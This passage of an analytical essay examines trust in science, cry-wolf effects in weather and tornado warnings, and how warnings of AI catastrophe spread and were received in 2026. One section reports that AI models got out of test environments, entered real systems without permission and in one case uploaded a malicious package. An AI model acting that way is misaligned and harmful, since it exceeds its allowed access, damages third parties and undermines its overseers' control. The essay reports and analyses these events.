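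Trust in scientists also differs by party in Britain. The Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science commissioned a survey of 4,262 adults in May 2026, described in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). Sixty-three percent rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, and only 5 percent rated it at three or lower. But half of the supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, thought scientists were "in cahoots" with politicians and business, compared with 27 percent of the public. Only 42 percent of the public had high trust in scientists who work for the government. These results come from a single year, so they cannot show whether the pandemic created the party divide.

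Some of the loss of public trust in Britain had little to do with science. The inquiry found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers had undermined public confidence in their governments. In late 2021, people who had missed a relative's funeral learned that Johnson's staff had held parties. This gave even those who accepted all the science behind the rules a reason to distrust the people who made them.

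Worldwide, trust in science rose and then fell. *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, covers 108 countries that the Wellcome Trust surveyed three times. The share of people with at least some trust was 77 percent in 2018, 80 percent in 2020 and 72 percent in 2025. People who were struggling financially trusted science least, and in parts of Africa trust did not rise in 2020. A Wellcome official said the surveys show where trust has fallen but not why, so the pandemic's contribution to the global fall is unknown. Overall trust is not low. In a study of 68 countries described in University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*, average trust in scientists was 3.62 out of 5.

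Americans appear to trust science more in Wellcome's surveys than in Pew's. Fifty-two percent told Wellcome they trusted science "a lot", twice the global figure, though Salisbury, in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, notes wide gaps between religious and non-religious Americans and between cities and the countryside. The two organisations asked different questions, and somebody can trust science as a way of finding things out but doubt that scientists act in the public's interest. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, makes a similar point about wealthy democracies, where general trust is high but some groups refuse to do what scientists recommend.

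Distrust of scientists did not automatically lead people to doubt every danger scientists describe. Some critics now call warnings about AI a repeat of the COVID-19 panic. In a poll by the Survey Center on American Life (2023), 77 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans agreed that vaccine requirements are important for public health, but 26 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans worried about AI turning against humanity. If anger over COVID-19 simply made people dismiss the next warning, Republicans would probably have been less worried about AI than Democrats. However, party is a crude measure of how people remember the pandemic, and Republicans may have had other reasons to worry about AI.

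### Opposite lessons in later policy

Many people concluded from the pandemic that governments had acted on the warnings too late, and others that experts had used fear to justify excessive control. Documents support parts of both views. On 22 March 2020 behavioural scientists advising the British government suggested using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to make complacent people feel more personally threatened. In December 2020 Hancock proposed in a private message to "frighten the pants off everyone" with news of a more contagious variant. That variant was dangerous, and the inquiry criticised all four governments for responding to it too slowly. In the United States, Francis Collins, who had led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in 2023 that public health officials had put infinite value on saving a life and none on the disruption to other people's lives.

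People who believed experts had gone too far gained power in Washington in 2025. Jay Bhattacharya, who had co-written a declaration against lockdowns in October 2020, became head of the NIH. In March the health department tried to cancel more than $11 billion in grants to states and other recipients, saying it would no longer spend money on "a non-existent pandemic". In May it cancelled a contract with Moderna worth about $590 million to develop vaccines against flu strains that might cause a pandemic, including bird flu. In August it ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on vaccines that use messenger RNA, the technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines.

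These decisions also had causes other than the pandemic. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years before 2020, and he justified the August decision by claiming that this kind of vaccine protects poorly against respiratory infections. Most voters had not asked for less research. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 76 percent of Republicans said that government investment in science was worthwhile, and the share of all adults who thought so had risen by six points since 2023, mainly because more Republicans agreed. Many people who distrust scientists apparently still want the government to fund science.

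Trump and his administration have criticised WHO over late warnings and international health rules over censorship. When he first tried to leave WHO in 2020, Trump accused it of being too slow and too trusting of China. His order of 20 January 2025 to leave began by citing the organisation's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic". In July 2025 his administration rejected new international health rules, partly because it feared they would encourage the kind of censorship it said had occurred during the pandemic. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, leaving the United States outside the body that declares international health emergencies.

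Britain mostly acted on the belief that it had responded too late. It bought more than five million doses of a bird flu vaccine in December 2024, supported the international pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, and that autumn ran its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus. In its reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged many lessons from mistakes and failures, as well as from successes. But Pegasus will help only if officials act on its findings, which they largely failed to do after Cygnus. The government has reduced foreign aid to pay for defence. In June 2025 it pledged £1.25 billion to Gavi over five years, down from £1.65 billion, although Gavi's vaccines help to stop outbreaks abroad before they reach Britain.

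## What studies of false alarms show about later warnings

Boris Johnson mentioned BSE and bird flu when he explained why he had not panicked in January 2020. Recollections like his cannot show how often false alarms weaken the response to the next warning, and health scares are too few and too different from one another to measure this effect well. Most measurements therefore come from warnings about tornadoes, floods and icy roads, which forecasters issue often and can check against what happened.

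### Why most justified warnings come to nothing

Even honest, skilled forecasters have to raise many false alarms. If protection costs $1 and prevents a $50 loss, people should act when the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. A forecaster who follows this rule will issue warnings when the chance is 3 percent or 8 percent, and more than nine in ten of those warnings will be false alarms. If the protection prevents only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent.

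*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the body. Vomiting does little harm and poison can kill, so a healthy body will sometimes vomit when there is no poison, much as a good smoke alarm will sometimes go off over burnt toast. Better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety. Otherwise, the only way to reduce them is to warn less often and miss more real events.

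In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) quantified this trade-off with a game. Students ran a road-salting company for 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Some players received computer advice to salt once the chance of freezing reached 10 percent, and others only once it reached 20, 30 or 40 percent. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 nights. The table shows what would have happened to a player who always followed the advice.

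| Chance at which the computer advised salting | Nights salted | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Even the best advice produced false alarms 64 percent of the time. Reducing the rate to 53 percent would have left the roads icy on 11 of the 18 freezing nights and cost another $15,000.

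### How players responded to the advice

Players often ignored the computer's advice, and in an earlier version of the game they gave up on it after an average of three nights. LeClerc measured the advice's influence by comparing players' decisions with those of students who saw only a temperature forecast. When the computer advised salting at 20 or 30 percent, players made the recommended choice about a tenth more often than students without advice. At 10 and 40 percent, the advice had little or no influence. Players trusted the computer more when it gave fewer false alarms, but no group's average trust reached 3 on a scale from 1 to 6.

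*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the journal version of the experiment, concluded that very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Too many false alarms put people off, but LeClerc suspected that too many missed freezes did as well.

Telling players the probability of freezing helped much more. Among players who received the best advice, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more often. Their decisions had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for players who saw only the advice. The lowest possible cost was $920, so showing the probability closed nearly half of the gap. A likely reason is that a forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice does not look wrong after a mild night.

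Stated odds can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17 percent. But when the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, players who saw the percentage salted less often than players who saw only a temperature, perhaps because one chance in five seemed too small to bother with. LeClerc suggested comparing the risk with its usual level, as doctors do when they tell smokers that they are almost six times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, but such comparisons can make people too cautious.

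Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, found a similar benefit from probabilities in a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying for protection and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest. The chance of the loss averaged 50 percent, so students should normally have paid if protection cost 25 tokens and taken the risk if it cost 75. Bolton and Katok wanted to know when a forecast would persuade people to depart from their usual choice.

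In rounds when players with expensive protection should have paid for it, those who saw the probability paid 88 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw only a recommendation. When players with cheap protection should have taken the risk, the figures were 94 and 68 percent. Recommendations were slightly better at keeping people to their usual choice. Each forecast that turned out wrong made players less likely to follow the next one that called for a change, and this effect was more than 50 percent larger when players had not seen the probability. In a second study, explaining how the recommendation was calculated did not make up for leaving out the probability.

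These experiments show that a cry-wolf effect can occur and that the size of the effect depends on how the warning is worded. But the players were students with a few dollars at stake, and they found out after every decision whether the danger had been real.

### Tornado warnings and the people who hear them

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but outside the laboratory nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false. The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). The study compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), adjusting for other differences such as tornado strength and length of advance warning. It estimated that a ratio one standard deviation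 higher, a typical step up from the average, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

They also estimated that longer advance warning saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. Warning more readily would therefore give the public more time but make people somewhat less attentive to warnings, with no overall reduction in casualties. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for warning, and they now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

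Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and had no direct information on who had taken shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done. They telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. When rating how common false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65 percent chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. To 41 percent it meant a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few mentioned lies.

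A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were, but it did predict whether they took protective action. The regression implies that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower. This is puzzling, because people can hardly lose faith in warnings over false alarms they have not noticed. They may have formed a vague impression that warnings usually come to nothing without being able to estimate how often.

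Another explanation is that the counties differed in other ways. Everyone interviewed in a county shared the same false-alarm ratio and the same storm, so there were only 17 ratios to compare. A violent tornado hit Riley County, Kansas, while the warning in Denver was a false alarm, so people in Riley County had more reason to shelter, whatever they thought of earlier warnings. Only 11 percent of the sample responded, and women and people over 65 were overrepresented. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

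Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They surveyed about 4,160 people online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. Respondents thought 39 percent of the tornado warnings in their area were false, but the average in their counties was about 87 percent. Neither the actual percentage nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously are more likely to notice when nothing happens.

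After a false alarm, respondents felt much more relief and gratitude than they had during the warning, but no more anger. Fifty-eight percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38 percent said they would second-guess them. People tend to answer such questions in ways that make them look good. Any effect of a county's actual false alarm ratio would also have been hard to detect, because about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

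The surveys even give conflicting results on the effect of perceived false alarms. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, cite a survey of 640 students in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1 percent for each extra percentage point of warnings they thought were false. Lim and colleagues found that the odds of taking action rose by about the same amount for each extra point.

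The casualty figures deserve the most weight because they do not depend on what people remember or admit. Judging by these figures, frequent false alarms probably lead to some deaths. But there is little evidence in the surveys that people stop listening to warnings altogether.

Officials sometimes blame the cry-wolf effect without checking whether there were many false alarms. In October 2018, flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude, a region of southern France. Forecasters had issued an orange alert and raised it to red only after several towns were under water. A representative of the interior ministry said people no longer took orange alerts seriously because forecasters used them so often. However, *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) reports only three orange alerts for rain and flooding in the Aude that year, the latest of them days before the disaster. The rain during that alert had probably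 soaked the ground and made the later flood worse.

### A model of trust in flood warnings

Sawada and colleagues built a simple simulation to explore how trust and floods might affect each other over 1,000 years. In each simulated year, forecasters estimate the chance that a river will overflow and issue a warning if that chance exceeds a set threshold. A correct warning raises public trust by 0.1, and a false alarm or a missed flood lowers it by 0.1. A year with neither a warning nor a flood leaves trust unchanged.

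The public also remembers past floods. Memory rises with the damage a flood causes and then fades by 2.8 percent a year, so it halves in about 24 years. How well people prepare, P, is the average of memory, E, and trust, T:

P = ½E + ½T

In one run of a flood model, a series of false alarms over about ten years reduced trust. When a severe flood came twelve years later, forecasters warned of it correctly, but it did more damage than in a version of the model without trust. Trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare, because people there had little memory of floods to motivate them. If false alarms damaged trust more than missed floods did, forecasters did better by warning less often.

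The simulation cannot show that the cry-wolf effect exists, because Sawada and colleagues built the effect into it. They acknowledge that the data do not fully support their rule for trust. The rule also lowers trust equally after every false alarm, whether the forecaster said a flood was certain or gave it a one-in-ten chance, though a fair listener would treat those two forecasters very differently.

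### What a fair listener would conclude

Suppose two kinds of warner both put the chance of every possible disaster at 10 percent. Warner A is right, while warner B exaggerates a true chance of 1 percent. A listener who does not know which kind is speaking starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then hears five warnings, none of which is followed by a disaster.

Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be A, whose warnings each have a 10 percent chance of coming true, or B, whose warnings each have a 1 percent chance. The probability of five false alarms in a row is about 0.59 (0.9⁵) if the warner is A and about 0.95 (0.99⁵) if the warner is B. After five false alarms, the listener's confidence that the warner is A should therefore fall from 50 percent to about 38 percent, or 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95).

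The listener should still act on the sixth warning if protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, which makes it worthwhile at any risk above 2 percent. There is a 38 percent chance that the risk is 10 percent and a 62 percent chance that it is 1 percent, so the overall risk is about 4.5 percent. Protection would stop being worthwhile only after 22 non-events in a row. If the sixth warning came true, the listener's confidence that the warner is A would rise from 38 to 86 percent, because the event was ten times as likely if the warner was A.

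A single non-event would refute a warning that disaster was certain, but not a warning that gave it a low probability. The online post *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes the same distinction. Officials in 1976 gave no probability for a swine flu pandemic, so the public had to guess how confident they had been and could not calculate how much the lack of a pandemic should count against them.

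The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent and that the precautions do not prevent the event. Salting a road does not change the temperature, so a mild night is a fair test of the forecast. But vaccination can stop an epidemic, which can make an accurate warning look like a false alarm. This is known as the preparedness paradox.

Real listeners may react more strongly than this. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers used probability forecasts. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and offered to pay less for a real forecasting service. Lower confidence in the forecasts was reasonable, but it should not have led to worse decisions if the forecasts were still useful.

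People also find it hard to weigh different kinds of mistake. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested how much people would pay for warning signals of varying accuracy. The results were most consistent with people not distinguishing between false alarms and missed events, although one can do far more harm than the other. Someone who treats the two as equally bad will reject a warning system that gives many false alarms to avoid missing one disaster.

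### From frequent local warnings to rare global ones

Health warnings are rarer than tornado warnings, and there is much less evidence on how false alarms affect people's responses to later ones. The French surveys after the 2009 pandemic measured distrust of vaccines, not of warnings. Research on COVID-19 often assumes that false alarms cause fatigue. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme*, which discusses testing people without symptoms, cites the fable of the boy who cried wolf to suggest that people who isolate needlessly when infections are rare may stop cooperating when infections are common. This is plausible, but the paper offers only the fable as evidence and does not measure later behaviour.

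Health warning systems also have to accept some false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* compares ways of predicting local COVID-19 outbreaks in the United States. The simplest method gave 617 false alarms, about 1.7 for every outbreak that occurred. The best method, which combined several sources of data, gave 110.

Volcano warnings resemble warnings about global catastrophe more closely, because major eruptions are rare and a missed one can destroy a town. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated people living near La Soufrière, and the feared eruption never came. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, later reviewers judged the evacuation justified, while the failure to warn people before the deadly 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia has drawn lasting criticism. The article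 recommends presenting alerts as signs of increased risk, like fire-danger ratings, because people lose faith fastest in alerts that sound like yes-or-no predictions. These lessons come from history rather than measurement, but they agree with the experiments on stated probabilities.

People have more experience with tornado warnings than with warnings of global catastrophe. The average respondent in Lim and colleagues' study lived in a county that had more than twelve tornado warnings in five years, all from the same agency and each settled within hours. A person may hear only a few warnings of worldwide disaster in a lifetime, from different experts about different dangers. Suppose one expert correctly estimates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per decade, and another gives the same estimate when the true chance is 0.5 percent. A listener who hears one of them, and starts with even odds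 that it is the correct one, should still put that chance at 49 percent after a decade without a catastrophe, because the quiet decade provides almost no evidence either way. A few disasters that did not happen are therefore a weak reason to dismiss a new warning, but the person giving it has also had little chance to earn trust.

A track record also mainly reflects the people and methods behind it. The failed 1976 flu forecast is some evidence of how well flu specialists judged new viruses at the time, but very little evidence of how well computer scientists judge AI. Any claim that experts of every kind exaggerate has to account for the times they gave false reassurance, as they did over BSE.

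A tornado warning may send a family to the basement for half an hour, while a warning about a global danger may require governments to spend money or restrict an industry for years. People might tolerate fewer false alarms when responding to each one is more of a burden. Hurricanes provide a partial test, since evacuation is expensive and disruptive. LeClerc cites a 1991 review that found most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. But households made those decisions, and none of these studies tested how ministers respond after paying for a precaution that proved unnecessary.

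The benefit of stating probabilities may also be smaller for rare dangers. The chances in LeClerc's game ranged from 8 to 51 percent, and players could see over 60 nights that the forecasts were roughly right. Nobody can check the probability of an event that has never happened in this way. If the figure is low, it could also have the discouraging effect that LeClerc found at around 20 percent. Stating a probability is still better than implying certainty, because a single year without disaster refutes a warning that one was certain to happen that year.

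The most direct evidence on rare, large-scale risks concerns the people who give warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. Participants were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large dangers because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when there was little objective evidence, both of which are common when a hazard is new. Letting experts warn anonymously reduced this reluctance.

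This supports the idea that fear of blame can silence officials, which the French mask records could not establish. But the reluctance came from the blame people expected, which could be worse than the blame they would actually receive. People in the tornado surveys mostly reported relief when a warning turned out to be false.

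## Warnings of AI catastrophe: how they spread and how they were received

People hesitate to warn of an unlikely catastrophe because they expect blame if nothing happens. Even so, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause human extinction. Health scares usually begin with sick people or animals, or with tumours in laboratory mice, but warnings about AI spread for years before anyone could point to an event. American polls from 2026 show widespread worry, which suggests that earlier false alarms did not lead the public to ignore these warnings.

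### Alarm without a disaster

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the social amplification of risk framework (SARF) to tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that tweets connecting AI with danger, mostly human extinction, became prominent after the last quarter of 2014. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements, rather than actual disasters, had driven the perceived risk so far.

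Most of the scares studied by the researchers who developed SARF began with an accident or contamination, and scientists then passed on the signal and reworded it. With AI, the scientists were the source of the signal. Listeners had no damaged reactor or sick cow to look at, so they had to decide whether to believe the scientists. The warnings also had an unusual ripple effect, because worried people founded institutes and companies. OpenAI, which critics now call reckless, began in 2015 partly because its founders feared that others would build AI carelessly. Twitter users are not typical of the public, and counting tweets cannot show whether the alarm was excessive.

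In February 2019 OpenAI gave an early warning about a particular AI system, GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It released a small version and held back the full one because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company called this an experiment and said it might be the wrong decision. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the program might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

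OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned spam and propaganda, not mass death, but people who remember only the headlines may count it as a false alarm about AI catastrophe. The precaution also had few downsides, and the company reviewed it every few months. Neustadt and Fineberg wished that officials had handled the swine flu vaccine in much the same way.

The warnings became broader in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had signed by the time the press reported it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the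 risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and, as the law professor Ryan Calo noted in Undark, a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice.

By mentioning pandemics, the signers invited people to judge AI by their memories of COVID-19. Someone who had lost a parent to the virus might take the comparison very differently from someone who had lost a business to lockdown. The sentence gave no probability or date. That made it easier for people who disagreed about both to sign, but, as in 1976, the public could not tell how confident the experts were.

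### From forecasts to events

In the summer of 2026, people who warned about AI could finally point to events. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

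People can accept that these break-ins happened without trusting a forecaster. The break-ins killed no one, but they had high signal value because they suggested that the companies did not fully control their own systems. They are good evidence that a model can do damage outside a test while pursuing a task someone gave it, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, since a human mistake had connected the models to the internet.

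On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

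Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the next day, and over 150 million when Fortune (2026) reported on it soon afterwards. More senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023, according to another Fortune article (2026), which attributed the different response this time to the post's reach and the political moment. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a debate, and suggested that the posts might have been a last straw for people already uneasy about AI.

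SARF offers further reasons for the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Kasperson and colleagues gave a resignation on grounds of conscience as one example of a harmless event with high signal value. Companies usually dispute what a departing employee says about them, but a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic confirmed Coxon's account. The break-ins had also been in the news for weeks. These reasons are easy to find after the fact, however. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, was far better known than Coxon when he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. A theory that relies on the drama of a resignation would have predicted a bigger reaction to Hinton's than to Coxon's.

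The message changed as it spread. Coxon had written about what could happen by the end of the decade and Hubinger about the chance of extinction within ten years, but Axios summarised the warning as one about "this decade". Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, attributed a flat figure of 10 percent to two Anthropic employees. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the resignation in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although the event involved no action by an AI system. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

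### What Americans told pollsters

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Their figures differ widely because they asked different questions.

The firm Public First surveyed people online for the news site Politico, and Sputnik published the full breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development, conducted by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports an earlier poll that asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

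| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | Likely: 27% |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain: 17%. Large or moderate: 46%. Small: 15%. None: 7% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very: 38%. Somewhat: 35%. Not so or not at all: 25% |
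| Labow | 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% |

The share of Americans who "believe in" AI catastrophe could therefore be 17, 27 or 78 percent, depending on what the phrase means. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added together the first two groups in the Politico poll. "Concerned" is particularly ambiguous, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably be very concerned about so great a loss. So Quinnipiac's 73 percent is not the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

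The question about speed measures something different, since people may think AI is moving too fast because it threatens their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, though, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

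Outright disbelief is uncommon by any of these measures. Only 7 percent told Politico's pollsters that there was no risk. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and reached the conclusion in its title. It covers attitudes to AI in general, but it makes it less likely that one oddly worded question produced the pessimism.

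Much of this worry existed before September. In February, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 percent said so in a YouGov (2026) poll in May. The 64 percent in late September was close to the February figure and below the May one. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also barely changed between Quinnipiac's polls in March and September. Most people who read Coxon's post probably already thought AI was advancing too quickly.

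Polls on worry about extinction go back further, but their questions have not been consistent. In April 2023, a YouGov poll found 46 percent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Forty-four percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to do so, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons and 25 percent for an alien invasion. Part of the apparent large increase from 46 percent to Quinnipiac's 73 percent may come from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival, which is a weaker condition than ending the human race.

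### Believing the danger and ranking it low

In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. People who dismissed the warning as another swine flu would not have said extinction was likely, so these voters seem to have accepted the warning but worried about other issues instead.

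Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found the same low priority in other countries. They surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In earlier polls about 60 percent had said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know why three years of prominent warnings had not moved the public to demand action, and they offer three psychological reasons:

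- People avoid thinking about their own deaths, so they dismiss a message that raises the subject.
- They underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so forecasts of rapid progress seem unrealistic.
- They engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover outside the cinema.

None of these reasons involves memories of false alarms, so if they are right, extinction warnings would have had trouble even in a country that had never had a health scare. The evidence for them varies. Many Labs 4, a large collaborative project, failed to reproduce one of the best-known findings behind the theory that people become defensive when reminded of death. The argument from experience fits the historical record better. Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did influence opinion,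 and they attribute this to its audience knowing what had happened to Hiroshima and other cities in the Second World War. Taiwan's reaction to news from Wuhan in 2020 also showed that people respond more readily to warnings of a familiar danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and extinction came last in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, while searches about AI regulation rose in August 2025, after news reports about teenagers and suicide. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in finding that extinction warnings fail. Coxon's 150 million views show that an extinction warning can attract a lot of attention, at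 least when it comes with a human story, but people can read a post without acting on it, so the views don't measure whether it mobilised anyone.

### Suspicion of the people giving warnings

AI companies have given some of the most prominent warnings about AI, whereas no cheesemaker or cattle farmer gave such warnings about their own products in the health scares. Calo wrote in 2023 that most signers of the one-sentence statement were probably sincere but that the industry stood to gain. He argued that talking about a distant threat cost companies less than fixing the errors, bias and job losses that AI was already causing. He also called doomsaying "great marketing" because it advertised the product as immensely powerful.

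Others made similar accusations in 2026. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who described company leaders' warnings as part fundraising and part self-justification, and a communications consultant who thought the leaders might simply be honest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people called Hubinger's post either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Coxon seems to have expected the charge. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, having left two months before his shares would have vested.

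Coxon's sacrifice weakens the marketing explanation in his case. Hubinger still worked for the company, but admitting that it has no plan to control its future products is an unlikely way to attract investors. Ball claims more broadly that the industry has spent years teaching the public to accept its story about superhuman machines. The industry did have a large platform, but the story is older than the companies accused of inventing it. Bostrom was a philosopher and Hawking a physicist, and the alarm that Neri and Cozman traced to 2014 came before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

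Calo also thought the danger was small, because he saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives. The break-ins of 2026 weaken his argument about containment, though a model that leaves a badly configured test has not shown hostile intent.

Most Americans share the suspicion of the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, and 73 percent were concerned about human survival. At least 47 percent must therefore have held both views. The two are compatible. When a company people distrust says its product might kill everyone, they may doubt both its motives for saying so and its ability to prevent it.

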